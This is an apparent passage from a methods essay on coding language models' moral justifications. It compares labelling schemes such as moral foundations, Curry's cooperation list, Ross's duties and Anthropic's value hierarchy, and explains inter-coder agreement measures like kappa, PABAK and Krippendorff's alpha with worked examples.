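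Atari and colleagues have since divided fairness into two foundations. Equality covers equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality covers rewards that match a person's merit or contribution. To test the division, they wrote 116 statements and cut them to 36 over several rounds, with more than 8,000 participants from 25 populations. Answers about equality and proportionality formed separate groups, and a person can hold both values, for example by wanting to reduce inequality while thinking that harder work deserves more pay.

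Dividing fairness into equality and proportionality matters especially for mirrored cases about politics. Atari and colleagues found that liberals tend to value equality more, while conservatives tend to value proportionality more. A model that offered each side the kind of fairness it prefers would look consistent if both kinds were coded as "fairness". Researchers who count words with the Moral Foundations Dictionary may still miss the difference, since Atari and colleagues list the dictionary among the tools that could be updated to reflect the division.

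Honesty has no foundation of its own, so coders have to assign it to another one. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022) describes a test that its coders had to pass by answering at least six of seven questions correctly. The correct answer was loyalty/betrayal for "Lying is wrong" and authority/subversion for a rule against sharing medical information without permission. Neither answer is obvious. The 2024 instructions associate loyalty with public behaviour that threatens a group's reputation and with a rival group, so coders following them would have little reason to file a private lie to a stranger under loyalty.

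Moral foundations also don't correspond neatly to ethical theories. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) associates care and fairness with consequentialism, and loyalty, authority and purity with deontology. But the fairness reason in G rests on what a volunteer has earned, not on any good result of paying her. And someone can defend obedience to the police purely on the ground that disorder gets people hurt. A researcher who used these associations to convert foundation labels into theory labels would misclassify both reasons.

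### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry argues that moral foundations theory has the wrong list because it has no method for drawing one up. His alternative, morality as cooperation, starts from game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices affect one another. In the Behavioral Scientist essay *What’s Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, he reasons that if morality consists of ways to cooperate, each well-established type of cooperation should have a matching type of morality. He finds seven:

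- *Family:* care for relatives
- *Group:* stand by one's group
- *Reciprocity:* return favours and make amends
- *Heroism:* be brave and generous
- *Deference:* respect superiors
- *Fairness:* divide disputed resources fairly
- *Property:* respect what others already possess

The five foundations leave out family, reciprocity, heroism and property, which are all on this list. Curry also objects to two of the foundations. He considers care too general, because people care for a child, a friend and a stranger for different reasons. He argues that purity grew out of avoiding disease, which is no more a problem of cooperation than avoiding predators.

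His other complaint is statistical. If there are five foundations, answers to the questionnaire should fall into five groups. In several countries, the answers fitted five groups worse than researchers normally accept. Two groups often fitted better, one with care and fairness and the other with loyalty, authority and purity.

Atari and colleagues accept much of the statistical criticism, which is partly why they wrote a new questionnaire. They reply that Curry's list omits purity, which matters a good deal outside the West. They also point out that the theory never had a fixed number of foundations, and they name liberty, honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency as candidates. Ownership is close to property on Curry's list. But leaving the list open does not resolve his main objection that, without a theory of cooperation, nobody can predict which foundations should be on it.

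Poor statistical fit is a weak argument for merging labels. A questionnaire shows which statements the same people endorse, and people who value obedience may also tend to value loyalty. But an appeal to a parent's authority is still a different reason from an appeal to team loyalty. Whether a scheme has labels for the reasons models give matters more than its statistical fit. The table shows how a coder would probably label seven short reasons under each scheme.

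| Reason | Five foundations | Six foundations | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both should get the same" | Fairness | Equality | Fairness |
| "She did most of the work" | Fairness | Proportionality | Fairness |
| "He helped you last year" | Fairness | Equality | Reciprocity |
| "He is your brother" | Loyalty | Loyalty | Family |
| "The bicycle belongs to her" | Unclear | Unclear | Property |
| "It defiles the body" | Purity | Purity | None |
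| "It would be a lie" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The third reason goes under equality because Atari and colleagues count balanced reciprocity as part of equality. They group returning a favour with sharing equally and label rewarding work separately. Curry's scheme has more labels, but it groups sharing equally with rewarding work and labels returning a favour separately, so adding counts together isn't enough to convert one scheme into the other.

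### Duties

Philosophers' lists of duties come closer to what a coder of principles needs, because a duty states what to do. The best known is by the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed several prima facie duties in 1930. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese-language dataset for testing models' understanding of ethics, explains a prima facie duty as one that holds unless another consideration overrides it. For example, we ordinarily have a duty not to lie, but a lie may be justified if it protects a friend from harm. Ross offered no formula for deciding which duty takes priority, so people have to judge each case.

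Machidon and colleagues used a ten-item list adapted from Robert Audi, a later philosopher who built on Ross:

| Ross | Ten-item list | A reason of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Promissory fidelity | "She gave her word" |
| | Veracity | "It would be a lie" |
| Reparation | Reparation | "He broke it, so he should mend it" |
| Gratitude | Gratitude | "They took her in when she had nowhere to go" |
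| Justice | Justice | "They are punishing the wrong man" |
| Beneficence | Beneficence | "A visit would cheer him up" |
| Self-improvement | Self-improvement | "She would be wasting her talent" |
| Non-maleficence | Harm | "Someone will get hurt" |
| | Freedom | "Nobody should force him" |
| | Respectfulness | "It humiliates her" |

Ross counted truthfulness as part of fidelity because he thought that entering a conversation implies a promise not to lie. Audi lists the two separately, so his list has a label for honesty, which the moral foundations lack.

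One act can breach several of these duties, because an act has many features and each duty concerns one of them. Suppose a doctor promises to tell a patient his test result, then says it was clear when it wasn't, and he puts off treatment he needs. She has lied, broken her promise and caused harm, and she has arguably treated him without respect. Because no single label is correct, Machidon and colleagues let their coders choose more than one duty, and they attribute some of the disagreement between coders to this overlap.

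Another scheme deals with overlap by asking separately about each of the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules. Five forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving people of freedom or of pleasure. The rest forbid deceiving, cheating, breaking promises, breaking the law and neglecting one's duty. *MoVa* (2025) has a language model consider two possible actions and, for each one, mark every rule 1 if the action violates it and 0 if it doesn't. Ten answers can form 1,024 patterns, which keeps far more information than one label. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), people answered similar questions only about actions they had first said cause harm or violate trust, so other actions got no rule labels.

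Both procedures label actions, and an action may break rules that its critic never mentions. A model could condemn the doctor solely because she broke her promise, but a coder who asks which rules she broke will also record deception and pain. To code the justification, the coder has to ask whether the text appeals to each rule.

Overlapping duties also make percentages hard to read. Machidon and colleagues compared people and models by each duty's share of all the duties chosen:

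share of a duty = times coders chose that duty / times they chose any duty

On everyday moral cases, respectfulness accounted for 25.7% of the three strongest models' choices and 18.4% of people's, while promissory fidelity and veracity had larger shares among people. Models may pay less attention to lies and broken promises, or they may notice them just as often but mark more duties per case, which would lower the shares of these two duties. Suppose a person and a model both judge ten cases of lying. If the person marks only veracity each time and the model marks both veracity and respectfulness, the share of veracity is 100% for the person and 50% for the model, although the model recognised every lie. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs the percentage of cases in which each coder chose the duty, as well as its share of all choices.

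A list of duties can also miss how a reason bears on a verdict. For some cases, Machidon and colleagues asked whether an excuse was irrelevant, impossible to fulfil, morally right or morally wrong. In one, somebody says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. Everybody rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't cancel the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. The same difference, which a coder with only the ten duties could not have recorded, appeared across the whole set. People most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the strongest models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

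The label "justice" has the same ambiguity as "fairness". Ross's duty of justice was to prevent or correct distributions of happiness that do not match people's merit. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which adapts his duties to test AI agents, combined his definition with summaries from two philosophy encyclopedias. One resulting definition requires distributing benefits and burdens evenly, so G fits Ross's wording and H fits the newer one. The paper also dropped gratitude from the final dataset because it was unclear what a grateful AI agent should do. Dropping it makes sense for an agent that books flights, but a model may well cite gratitude when it defends a verdict about a family.

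Longer lists can make coding less consistent if nobody checks the labels for overlap. *Western, Religious or Spiritual* (2023), a study of models' moral justifications, lists at least 18 principles. One is "Justice and Equality", which emphasises fairness, equality and impartiality, and the next is "Justice and Fairness", which emphasises justice, fairness and righteousness. A justification that appeals to fairness could go under either. Three other labels contain the word "compassion". Two coders who understood a text in the same way could therefore label it differently.

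### Labels built from the texts

Researchers can avoid forcing texts into a borrowed list of labels by drawing the labels from the texts themselves. In open coding, a method from qualitative social research, the coder reads a batch of texts and writes a short label beside each reason, staying close to the wording. She compares her labels, merges those that mean the same thing, splits those that cover different things, and defines each one that remains. She tries the list on new batches and revises it until she no longer needs to add labels. The list is then fixed, and other people can apply it. Samway and colleagues derived their 16 rationales through a short version of this process.

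*Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) lists values, rights and duties for each situation in free wording, without merging similar labels, and notes whether each supports or opposes the action. For giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for deaf students, it lists generosity in favour, and empathy and a "duty to consider others' needs" against. These labels suit the case well, and noting the direction is useful because a label alone doesn't show which verdict the reason supports. But another coder could easily have written "thoughtfulness" for the same duty, so unmerged labels may differ only in wording.

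Some researchers adapt an existing list. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, before running experiments in which models debated moral and other subjective questions. They put each of 300 questions to four models several times, then asked it again in different words and dropped it if any model changed its stance. They grouped the remaining 145 scenarios by hand under 11 principles (the main text gives 12, but the appendix lists 11). Nine come from Gert's rules. The researchers left out his rule about depriving people of pleasure and added "Do not discriminate" and "Do not violate privacy".

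They then divided the principles into 34 subcategories according to what each one had prevailed over. For example, "Do not break the law" has one subcategory for cases in which the model put the law before a promise and another for cases in which it put the law before its own benefit. These subcategories are more informative than the principle alone, because a model that puts the law before a bribe may not put it before a promise. However, each subcategory has only about four scenarios on average.

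Carro and colleagues report that the patterns were statistically robust for every model and category, partly because they had already removed more than half of the questions for inconsistency. The labels also describe the option a model chose, which may not match the reason it gave. One scenario asks whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation if the patient's insurance won't cover it and the doctor will have to pay for the supplies. Answering yes gets the label "Do not kill". Many philosophers would object that a doctor who declines lets the patient die but doesn't kill him, and a model could defend the operation as kind without mentioning killing.

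### Anthropic's hierarchy of values

People can't write and merge labels by hand for hundreds of thousands of texts, so Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automated most of the work. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values that the assistant expressed in each conversation, using one to four words per value. This produced 3,307 different values, with about four value mentions per conversation.

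To arrange them, the researchers used clustering, which groups items by similarity. The procedure went as follows:

1. A language model turned each value into a list of numbers, so that values with similar meanings had similar numbers.
2. An algorithm called *k*-means divided the values into groups with similar numbers.
3. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, worked from these groups to propose broader categories and remove duplicates.
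4. The procedure assigned every value to its best category and then renamed the categories to match their contents.
5. The categories went through the same steps until few enough remained.

The researchers decided in advance that the hierarchy would have four levels, with five categories at the top. From these numbers they calculated how much each level should shrink:

ratio between levels = (top categories / starting values)^(1 / (levels − 1))

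With 3,307 values, 4 levels and 5 top-level categories, the ratio between levels is about 0.115, which would give roughly 380 categories, then 44, then 5. The published hierarchy has 266, 26 and 5, presumably because the procedure also removed duplicates. The researchers then checked every category and rewrote names that were unclear or inaccurate.

The five top categories are practical values (31.4% of all mentions), epistemic values, which concern knowledge (22.2%), social values (21.4%), protective values (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%). The researchers chose the number of categories, so it doesn't show that Claude has five kinds of value. If they had asked for eight, the same conversations would have been divided differently.

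Six people checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They considered which values they would have named and whether the model's list covered them, and they approved the list in 79 conversations (98.8%). This test is easier to pass than one in which people label the conversations without seeing the model's answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another. The 98.8% applies only to extraction, so it doesn't show whether the values were put into sensible categories.

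Many of the values are not moral principles. The most common, helpfulness, appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, followed by professionalism and transparency. Huang and colleagues count any consideration that seems to guide a response, even if the model never mentions it. In one of their examples, taken from a public dataset, a user asked a chatbot to prove that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, and the chatbot referred the user to qualified scholars. The main prompt yielded epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. A second prompt, which covered only values the assistant had stated, yielded just epistemic humility and deference to expertise. The second prompt is better suited to coding justifications, because the aim there is to identify the reasons a text gives.

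The reviewers also had trouble with text that an assistant writes on someone else's behalf. If Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, "religious devotion" describes the prayer, but it's doubtful that the value is Claude's. A researcher collecting justifications would face the same doubt about a speech that a user asked a model to write for one side.

Clustering can also miss a change of principle, because it groups similar phrases and people often discuss opposing principles in the same terms. "Equal pay" and "merit pay" could easily end up together under a heading like "fair compensation". People would have to check each category for such pairs.

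### Fit and comparability

A scheme built from the texts can include values that an existing scheme leaves out. Huang and colleagues found that values like "logical coherence" were common in Claude's answers but appeared in few established lists of human values. A coder using a standard list would have had to ignore these values or put them in the wrong category.

Categories clustered from one model's conversations make it hard to compare that model with others. A second company that clustered its own model's conversations would get different categories, and even a category with the same name might contain different values. If Claude scored 14% on "protective values" and the other model 20%, we couldn't tell whether the difference came from the models or the categories. Huang and colleagues published their hierarchy, so others can apply it as a fixed list, although its categories may fit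 the second model less well.

Studies that borrow labels from the same theory may still not have comparable results. Coders in different studies may put lying under different moral foundations, or may disagree about whether Ross's duty of justice means reward by merit or equal shares. Results are comparable when coders work from the same definitions, instructions and examples, which a shared theory doesn't guarantee. Papers that use the Moral Foundations Dictionary meet this standard, but they also repeat the dictionary's mistakes.

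For research on changes of principle, I would start from a list of duties, because its labels already state what to do, and divide justice into "reward merit" and "share equally". Open coding of a sample can then add any missing labels. The results can still be compared with older studies if each new label fits within one of theirs. If 30 texts appeal to equal shares and 20 to merit, a researcher can report 50 for fairness and compare that with a study that used the five foundations. The older study's fairness count can't be split into merit and equal shares unless its texts are still available and someone recodes them.

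## Human coders and how far they agree

Splitting justice into "reward merit" and "share equally" only helps if coders can recognize each one in real texts. Suppose a model writes, "Give her the larger share, after everything she has done for the group." One coder might label this "reward merit" and another "gratitude". If this happens often, a difference between the labels of two justifications may come from the coders rather than the model. Researchers therefore have several people label the same texts and measure how far they agree.

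### Choosing and training coders

Most projects rely on a small team of students or researchers. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the largest projects. Undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California labelled 35,108 tweets with moral foundations. Of the 13 coders the paper describes, ten placed themselves on the liberal side, two on the conservative side and one in the middle. The researchers published these details so that others could check whether political views affected the labels. Anyone coding mirrored cases about political parties needs the same information about their coders, because a one-sided team may read one party's justifications more charitably.

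Other teams choose coders for their knowledge or their interest in the subject. For *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) hired people with a background in linguistics to find passages in German texts that use moral values to support a demand. Before the main work began, six of them practised on 200 passages, and the researchers revised the manual wherever it had caused confusion. A pilot like this takes little work compared with relabelling the whole collection.

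Coders need instructions on how much they may infer. Hoover and colleagues' coding guide includes the example of a message that calls current events around abortion reprehensible. A secular liberal who wrote it would probably be concerned about women's rights, which would be coded as fairness, while a conservative Christian might be concerned about purity. Coders can't tell which from the message alone, so Hoover and colleagues instruct them to rely mainly on what a text makes explicit. Coders can't read everything literally either, since someone who threatens to murder a dog for being too cute is not talking about harm.

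Coders also need to know whether to pick one label or several. Hoover and colleagues sometimes asked their coders which moral foundation was dominant in a tweet. The coders agreed well enough on whether a given foundation was present, but much less on which one was dominant, so the researchers recommend a separate yes-or-no decision for each foundation.

Training coders well doesn't prevent disagreements caused by different instructions. The Twitter guide lists "honesty" as an example word for fairness, whereas the *Moral Integrity Corpus* puts lying under loyalty. High agreement within one team therefore doesn't mean that another team would produce the same labels.

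### Reconciling different labels

Researchers usually want to combine independent coders' labels into one set, and the simplest method is a vote. Hoover and colleagues counted a label if at least half of a tweet's coders had chosen it, so two out of four were enough. Most of their tweets about the 2016 US presidential election had four coders, and of the 2,979 labels on which an even number of coders had voted, 61% were ties. Requiring more than half would have removed those ties, about 1,800 labels.

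Teams can also discuss their differences or ask an expert to decide. Becker and colleagues had two coders independently decide whether each passage moralised, and an expert settled their disagreements. One coder then assigned the finer labels and another reviewed them. Reviewing takes less time than coding afresh, but a reviewer who has seen the first coder's answer is more likely to accept it, so their judgments are no longer independent.

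The same project shows that coders can agree fairly well and still miss many moralising passages. The two independent coders had a kappa of 0.71, which is high for moral coding. Three experts then reread passages that the coders had classed as neutral in one part of the collection, the test set, and the team added 278 moralising passages as a result. In the finished test set, 45% of passages were moralising, compared with 18% elsewhere. Becker and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the special treatment of the test set.

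### Measures of agreement

Suppose two coders read 1,000 justifications and mark the ones that appeal to gratitude. Both mark the same 20 texts, each marks another 30 alone, and neither marks the remaining 920. They agree on 940 texts, so their raw agreement is 0.94. It is this high largely because gratitude is rare here, and two people who each marked 50 texts at random would also agree on most of the texts.

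Cohen's kappa, a measure for two coders, corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder marked 50 texts, or 5%. If they had picked these at random, the chance of both marking a given text would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance of neither marking it would be 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.905. The coders agreed on 94% of the texts, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. Random marking would produce about 95 disagreements, and the coders had 60, which is 37% fewer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse.

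Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, uses a fixed value for chance agreement. For a yes-or-no label it assumes that both answers are equally likely, which makes chance agreement 0.5:

PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1

The two coders have a PABAK of 0.88. PABAK depends only on raw agreement, so it does not show whether the coders found the same rare texts. It is useful to compare with kappa, because a large gap between the two indicates that one answer was much more common than the other. The table also includes two other pairs of coders.

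| Pair of coders | Both mark | First only | Second only | Neither | Raw | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare principle | 20 | 30 | 30 | 920 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Common principle | 470 | 30 | 30 | 470 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Second coder marks nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The first two pairs disagree about the same number of texts, but kappa is far higher when the principle is common. Some statisticians consider this unfair to coders who work on rare labels. PABAK is too lenient on rare labels. A second coder who never marks gratitude gets 0.90, more than the coder who found 20 of the first coder's 50 texts. Those 50 texts matter most in a study of justifications that cite gratitude, and the coder who found 20 agreed with the first coder on only 40% of them.

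Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more coders. For each text, it uses the share of coder pairs that agree. If two of three coders mark gratitude and the third doesn't, one of the three pairs agrees, so the text scores 1/3. The average of these shares over all texts replaces raw agreement in the formula, and chance agreement comes from how often the coders as a group used each label.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), which compares the moral judgments of people and models, gives the formula:

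alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For the gratitude example, alpha is 1 − 0.06 / 0.095, or 0.37, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it can be calculated when labels are missing, so not everybody has to code every text. It can also treat a small difference on a rating scale as less serious than a large one. *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025) needed a measure that allows missing labels because its 57 coders each received only 210 of about 2,100 YouTube comments. A typical comment had about six coders.

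Rare answers affect alpha in the same way as they affect kappa. In *SQuARe* (2023), a collection of sensitive questions and acceptable responses to them, all the coders gave the same answer to one item in 98% of cases, yet alpha was only 0.13. Chance agreement was very high because almost all the answers to that item were the same. Reporting only one of these figures would make the coding look either almost perfect or almost worthless.

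None of these measures suits coders who may choose several principles for one text, because two coders can then agree in part. Jaccard overlap gives them partial credit:

overlap = labels chosen by both coders / labels chosen by at least one

If one coder chooses harm and veracity, and the other chooses harm, veracity and justice, the overlap is 2/3. If the first had chosen only harm, it would be 1/3. Unlike kappa, this measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so two coders who add harm to almost every text will overlap substantially even if they read carelessly. An average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since the coders may have agreed completely on half of the texts and not at all on the rest, or partly on all of them.

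Researchers can raise any of these figures by merging labels. Suppose two coders sort 100 justifications into "share equally", "reward merit" and "other". They agree on 30 for equal shares, 30 for merit and 20 for other. On the remaining 20, one coder chooses equal shares and the other chooses merit, with each choosing merit ten times. Raw agreement is 0.80 and kappa is 0.69. If the researcher merges the first two labels into "fairness", both figures rise to 1.00, even though the coders are no better at their job. The researcher also can no longer detect a switch between equal shares and merit. Researchers should therefore measure reliability at the same level of detail they intend to use when comparing cases.

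Lo and colleagues use conventional terms for levels of agreement, calling an alpha of about 0.5 "moderate" and one of about 0.2 "fair". These terms don't establish whether the labels are good enough for a given purpose. Coders with moderate agreement may detect that a model cites harm twice as often in one set of cases as in another, but they could easily get a single pair of justifications wrong.

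### Corpora coded for moral foundations

Collections of texts (corpora) coded for moral foundations provide the most evidence about how well people agree on moral labels. Most contain social media posts, which are shorter and less explicit than a model's justifications, so their agreement figures don't apply directly to those justifications. They still show what raises and lowers agreement. The table compares three of these corpora.

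| Corpus | Coders per text | Treatment of disagreements | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Three or more | Some discussion early on | 0.16 to 0.38, depending on topic |
| MFTCXplain, Portuguese part | Two | One round of discussion | Above 0.6 for every label |
| Weibo | Three | Discussion until the coders agreed | 0.45 to 0.92, depending on topic |

The Twitter figures are Fleiss's kappas for all the foundations together. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) recalculated agreement on the same corpus with Krippendorff's alpha. They count 23 coders, ten more than the original paper reported. Agreement was low to moderate for every foundation, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

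*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 tweets in Portuguese, Italian, Persian and English, some of them hate speech. Each coder chose up to three labels per tweet and highlighted the words that supported each one. In the Portuguese part, kappa was between 0.61 and 0.80 for seven labels and above 0.80 for the other four. The highlighted words overlapped by 0.63 on average, so two coders could choose the same label for partly different reasons. Each of the other three languages had only one coder, so agreement can be calculated for only about a third of the corpus.

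The Portuguese coders scored higher partly because they discussed their disagreements after coding. Some of these disagreements came from misunderstandings of the task, which it was sensible to clear up. But a kappa calculated after discussion measures how far two people could reach agreement, while the Twitter kappas mostly measure how far people agreed without discussion. Comparison would have been easier if Trager and colleagues had reported kappas from both before and after the discussion.

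In *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024) had three trained students label about 25,700 Chinese posts. These coders too discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Kappa still ranged from 0.92 for posts about protecting animals to 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods. The students, the training and the foundations were the same throughout, so most of this difference must come from the topics. A post about a mistreated dog plainly appeals to care, but coders may disagree about whether a complaint about the cost of living is a moral statement.

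PABAK can help explain the low kappas for the Weibo posts. Posts about a film on the Chinese volunteer army had a kappa of 0.49 and a PABAK of 0.73, which suggests that the uneven mix of labels accounts for some of the low kappa. Posts about livelihoods had a kappa of 0.45 and a PABAK of 0.50, so the students really did disagree a good deal about those.

Topic mattered just as much on Twitter. The table gives some of Hoover and colleagues' results for single labels.

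| Label | Topic | Tweets with the label | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Black Lives Matter | 523 of 5,257 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Authority | Black Lives Matter | 276 of 5,257 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Authority | Baltimore protests | 17 of 5,593 | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| Harm | All Lives Matter | 735 of 4,424 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

For authority, kappa fell from 0.54 on one topic to about zero on the Baltimore protests, while PABAK hardly changed. Only 17 Baltimore tweets received the label, so the coders could agree on almost every tweet by not using it. When one coder did use it, the others were no more likely than chance to do the same. Agreement on harm in the All Lives Matter tweets was low by both measures, but rarity can't be the main explanation because the label was fairly common there.

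The choice of categories also affects agreement, although its effect is harder to isolate. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus (Trager and colleagues) has about 16,000 comments labelled with eight categories from the updated moral foundations theory, which divides fairness into equality and proportionality. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral judgment across languages, reports kappas between pairs of human coders of 0.90 for care, 0.66 for authority and 0.64 for proportionality, with equality among the bottom three alongside loyalty and purity. This suggests that people can apply proportionality fairly reliably but have trouble with equality. That is a problem for researchers who want to know whether a model has shifted from citing merit to citing equal shares, and clearer instructions for equality would probably help more than extra coders.

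Authority was one of the easier labels to agree on in that study but one of the harder ones on Twitter. Agreement on purity and loyalty was poor in both. This suggests that the difficulty comes partly from the foundations themselves and partly from the texts and instructions.

Training probably explains the least of the gap between the corpora, because all three teams trained their coders. To measure its effect, someone would have to give trained and untrained people the same texts, labels and instructions. The evidence is strongest for topic, because kappa varied so much between topics within a single team. It is next strongest for discussion between coders, which can also hide remaining differences.

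### People and models choosing principles

The corpora contain people's words. Machidon and colleagues gave people and models the same cases and the same list of principles, so we can compare agreement among people, among models, and between people and models.

The researchers took their 500 cases from ETHICS, an existing test of moral judgment, with 100 from each of its five parts. In commonsense cases, the reader judges whether an ordinary action is wrong; in deontology cases, whether an excuse releases someone from a duty; and in justice cases, whether someone's expectation is reasonable. The other two parts deal with overall welfare and character. The researchers kept short, clear cases that seemed to depend on a moral consideration and left out many that a reader could answer from factual knowledge or a word that gave away the answer.

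Three people from a pool of five judged each case. Seven models followed the same instructions. The frontier group, the most capable models in the study, consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The other group consisted of four smaller open models from the Gemma and GaMS families. When a person or model judged a commonsense action wrong, they also chose one or more of the ten duties. For deontology cases, they first said what was wrong with the excuse and could then also choose duties. For justice cases, they chose a single ground, such as "deserved".

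People agreed well on verdicts, with an average pairwise agreement of 0.881 and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.755. Since most cases allowed only two verdicts, this implies that all three people agreed on roughly 82% of cases. (If a share *u* of cases is unanimous and the rest split two to one, average agreement is *u* + (1 − *u*)/3.) The frontier models agreed with one another slightly more often, at 0.912.

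The frontier models matched people's majority verdicts 88 to 89% of the time, about as often as people matched each other (88.1%). The kappas differ more, at 0.849 to 0.857 for the models and 0.755 for people, because chance agreement differed. The kappa formula implies that it was about 0.22 for the models and 0.51 for people. The likeliest reason is that the models' calculation pooled the verdicts from all five parts, which have different names and so rarely match by chance. The models' higher kappas therefore don't show that they agree with people better than people agree with each other. A majority is also a different standard from another individual. With 82% of verdicts unanimous, the average person matched the majority about 94% of the time, helped by having a vote in it.

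Agreement was much lower on the reasons. The first two rows of the table give Jaccard overlap, and the last two give the share of pairs that chose the same answer. The last column shows agreement between people and models divided by agreement among people.

| Choice | Among people | Among frontier models | People and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 | 83% |
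| Principles, deontology | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 | 89% |
| Fault in the excuse, deontology | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 | 85% |
| Ground, justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 | 89% |

Machidon and colleagues find that people and models diverged most on the deontology principles, where they overlapped by only 0.235. But two people overlapped by only 0.265, so a model could hardly have done much better. The models came closest to the human figure there and in the justice cases, and they reached between 83% and 89% of it in every row. The figures for people and models combine all seven models, so they don't show how close the frontier models came on their own.

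On commonsense cases, the frontier models' choices overlapped by 0.687, far more than two people's did. The paper takes this as a sign that the gap between people and models isn't just noise, which is plausible because careless or random labels would also lower agreement among the models. Still, high overlap doesn't mean that the models read the cases better. They may have learned from similar data, or they may share a habit, such as citing respectfulness along with harm whenever somebody behaves badly. Jaccard does not correct for the overlap that shared habits produce.

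The toll-booth case illustrates the difficulty. Two of the three people called the car thief's excuse irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. Only one of the three pairs of people agreed on the flaw in the excuse. If the third person sided with the models, a third of the pairings between a person and a model also agreed, so the models differed from the people no more than the people differed from each other.

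The groups differ more clearly in another case, where someone is asked whether they should walk the dog soon and says no, because they walked him yesterday. All three people called this excuse irrelevant, while several models called it morally wrong and one accepted it. In a third case, someone who sold a customer a nice truck thinks they deserve the customer's recommendation. All three people thought this reasonable and deserved, but the frontier models thought it unreasonable. Cases where people agree with one another and models disagree with them are the best evidence that the two groups reason differently. Counting such cases would be more informative than comparing the averages.

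For the deontology cases, the paper again compares each principle's share of all choices. People chose promissory fidelity most often (26.9% of choices), and models chose it much less. Two coders can have identical shares and still disagree on every case. If one chooses harm for the first 50 cases and justice for the next 50, and the other does the reverse, both have a 50% share for each principle but never agree. On average, Claude's shares were close to people's and Gemini's were much further away, although the two models' verdicts were almost equally accurate. We can't tell from the shares or the accuracy whether a model and the people chose the same principle in the same case.

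Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that their five coders, all from a broadly Central European background, can't represent people in general. Each coder judged about 300 cases on average, so one person's habits could shift the results. If one of the five always marked disrespect when someone was rude, that would affect about three fifths of the rude cases. The structured choice of grounds covers only the commonsense, deontology and justice cases. For welfare and character, people and models wrote short explanations in their own words, which the researchers have not yet coded.

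### Disagreement as error

Coders sometimes get tired, overlook a sentence or forget a definition, and a researcher who treats every label as a considered opinion will keep the resulting mistakes. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* treats disagreement mainly as a result of such mistakes, which make it harder to train a program to recognise moral foundations. It proposes two ways of finding suspicious labels.

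One is entropy, which measures how evenly the coders' answers are spread. For a text on which a share *p* of coders choose a label and the rest don't:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 if all the coders agree, 0.92 if three coders split two to one, and 1 if four coders split two to two. The texts with the highest entropy are the first ones to reread. Entropy doesn't show which coder is mistaken, or whether any of them is.

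The other measure, the silhouette coefficient, is high when a text resembles the texts that share its label more than it resembles texts with a different label. If a coder labels a text "purity" but it reads like texts about fairness, the label will get a low score. A low score can reveal an individual coding mistake, but, as with clustering, a correct label can also score low when opposing principles are expressed in similar words.

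Treating disagreement between coders as error is practical, since most studies need one label per text. It also works well in clear cases. If a model's only justification is that an answer "would be a lie" and one of three coders labels this "gratitude", a majority vote gives the right label without losing useful information.

### Disagreement as legitimate difference

In other cases no label is uniquely right. Suppose a model says that a man should return a borrowed ladder "because his neighbour is counting on him". One coder may see an implied promise and another may see harm to the neighbour. Both can point to the same words, and rereading the definitions may not settle the matter. Hoover and colleagues expected many such disagreements. They told their coders to aim for consistency, but not to adopt rules of thumb that would raise agreement by overriding their own judgment. They thought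 training should stop before it starts "fabricating agreement". If trained coders still differ, the link between the text and the foundation may be weak or depend on circumstances.

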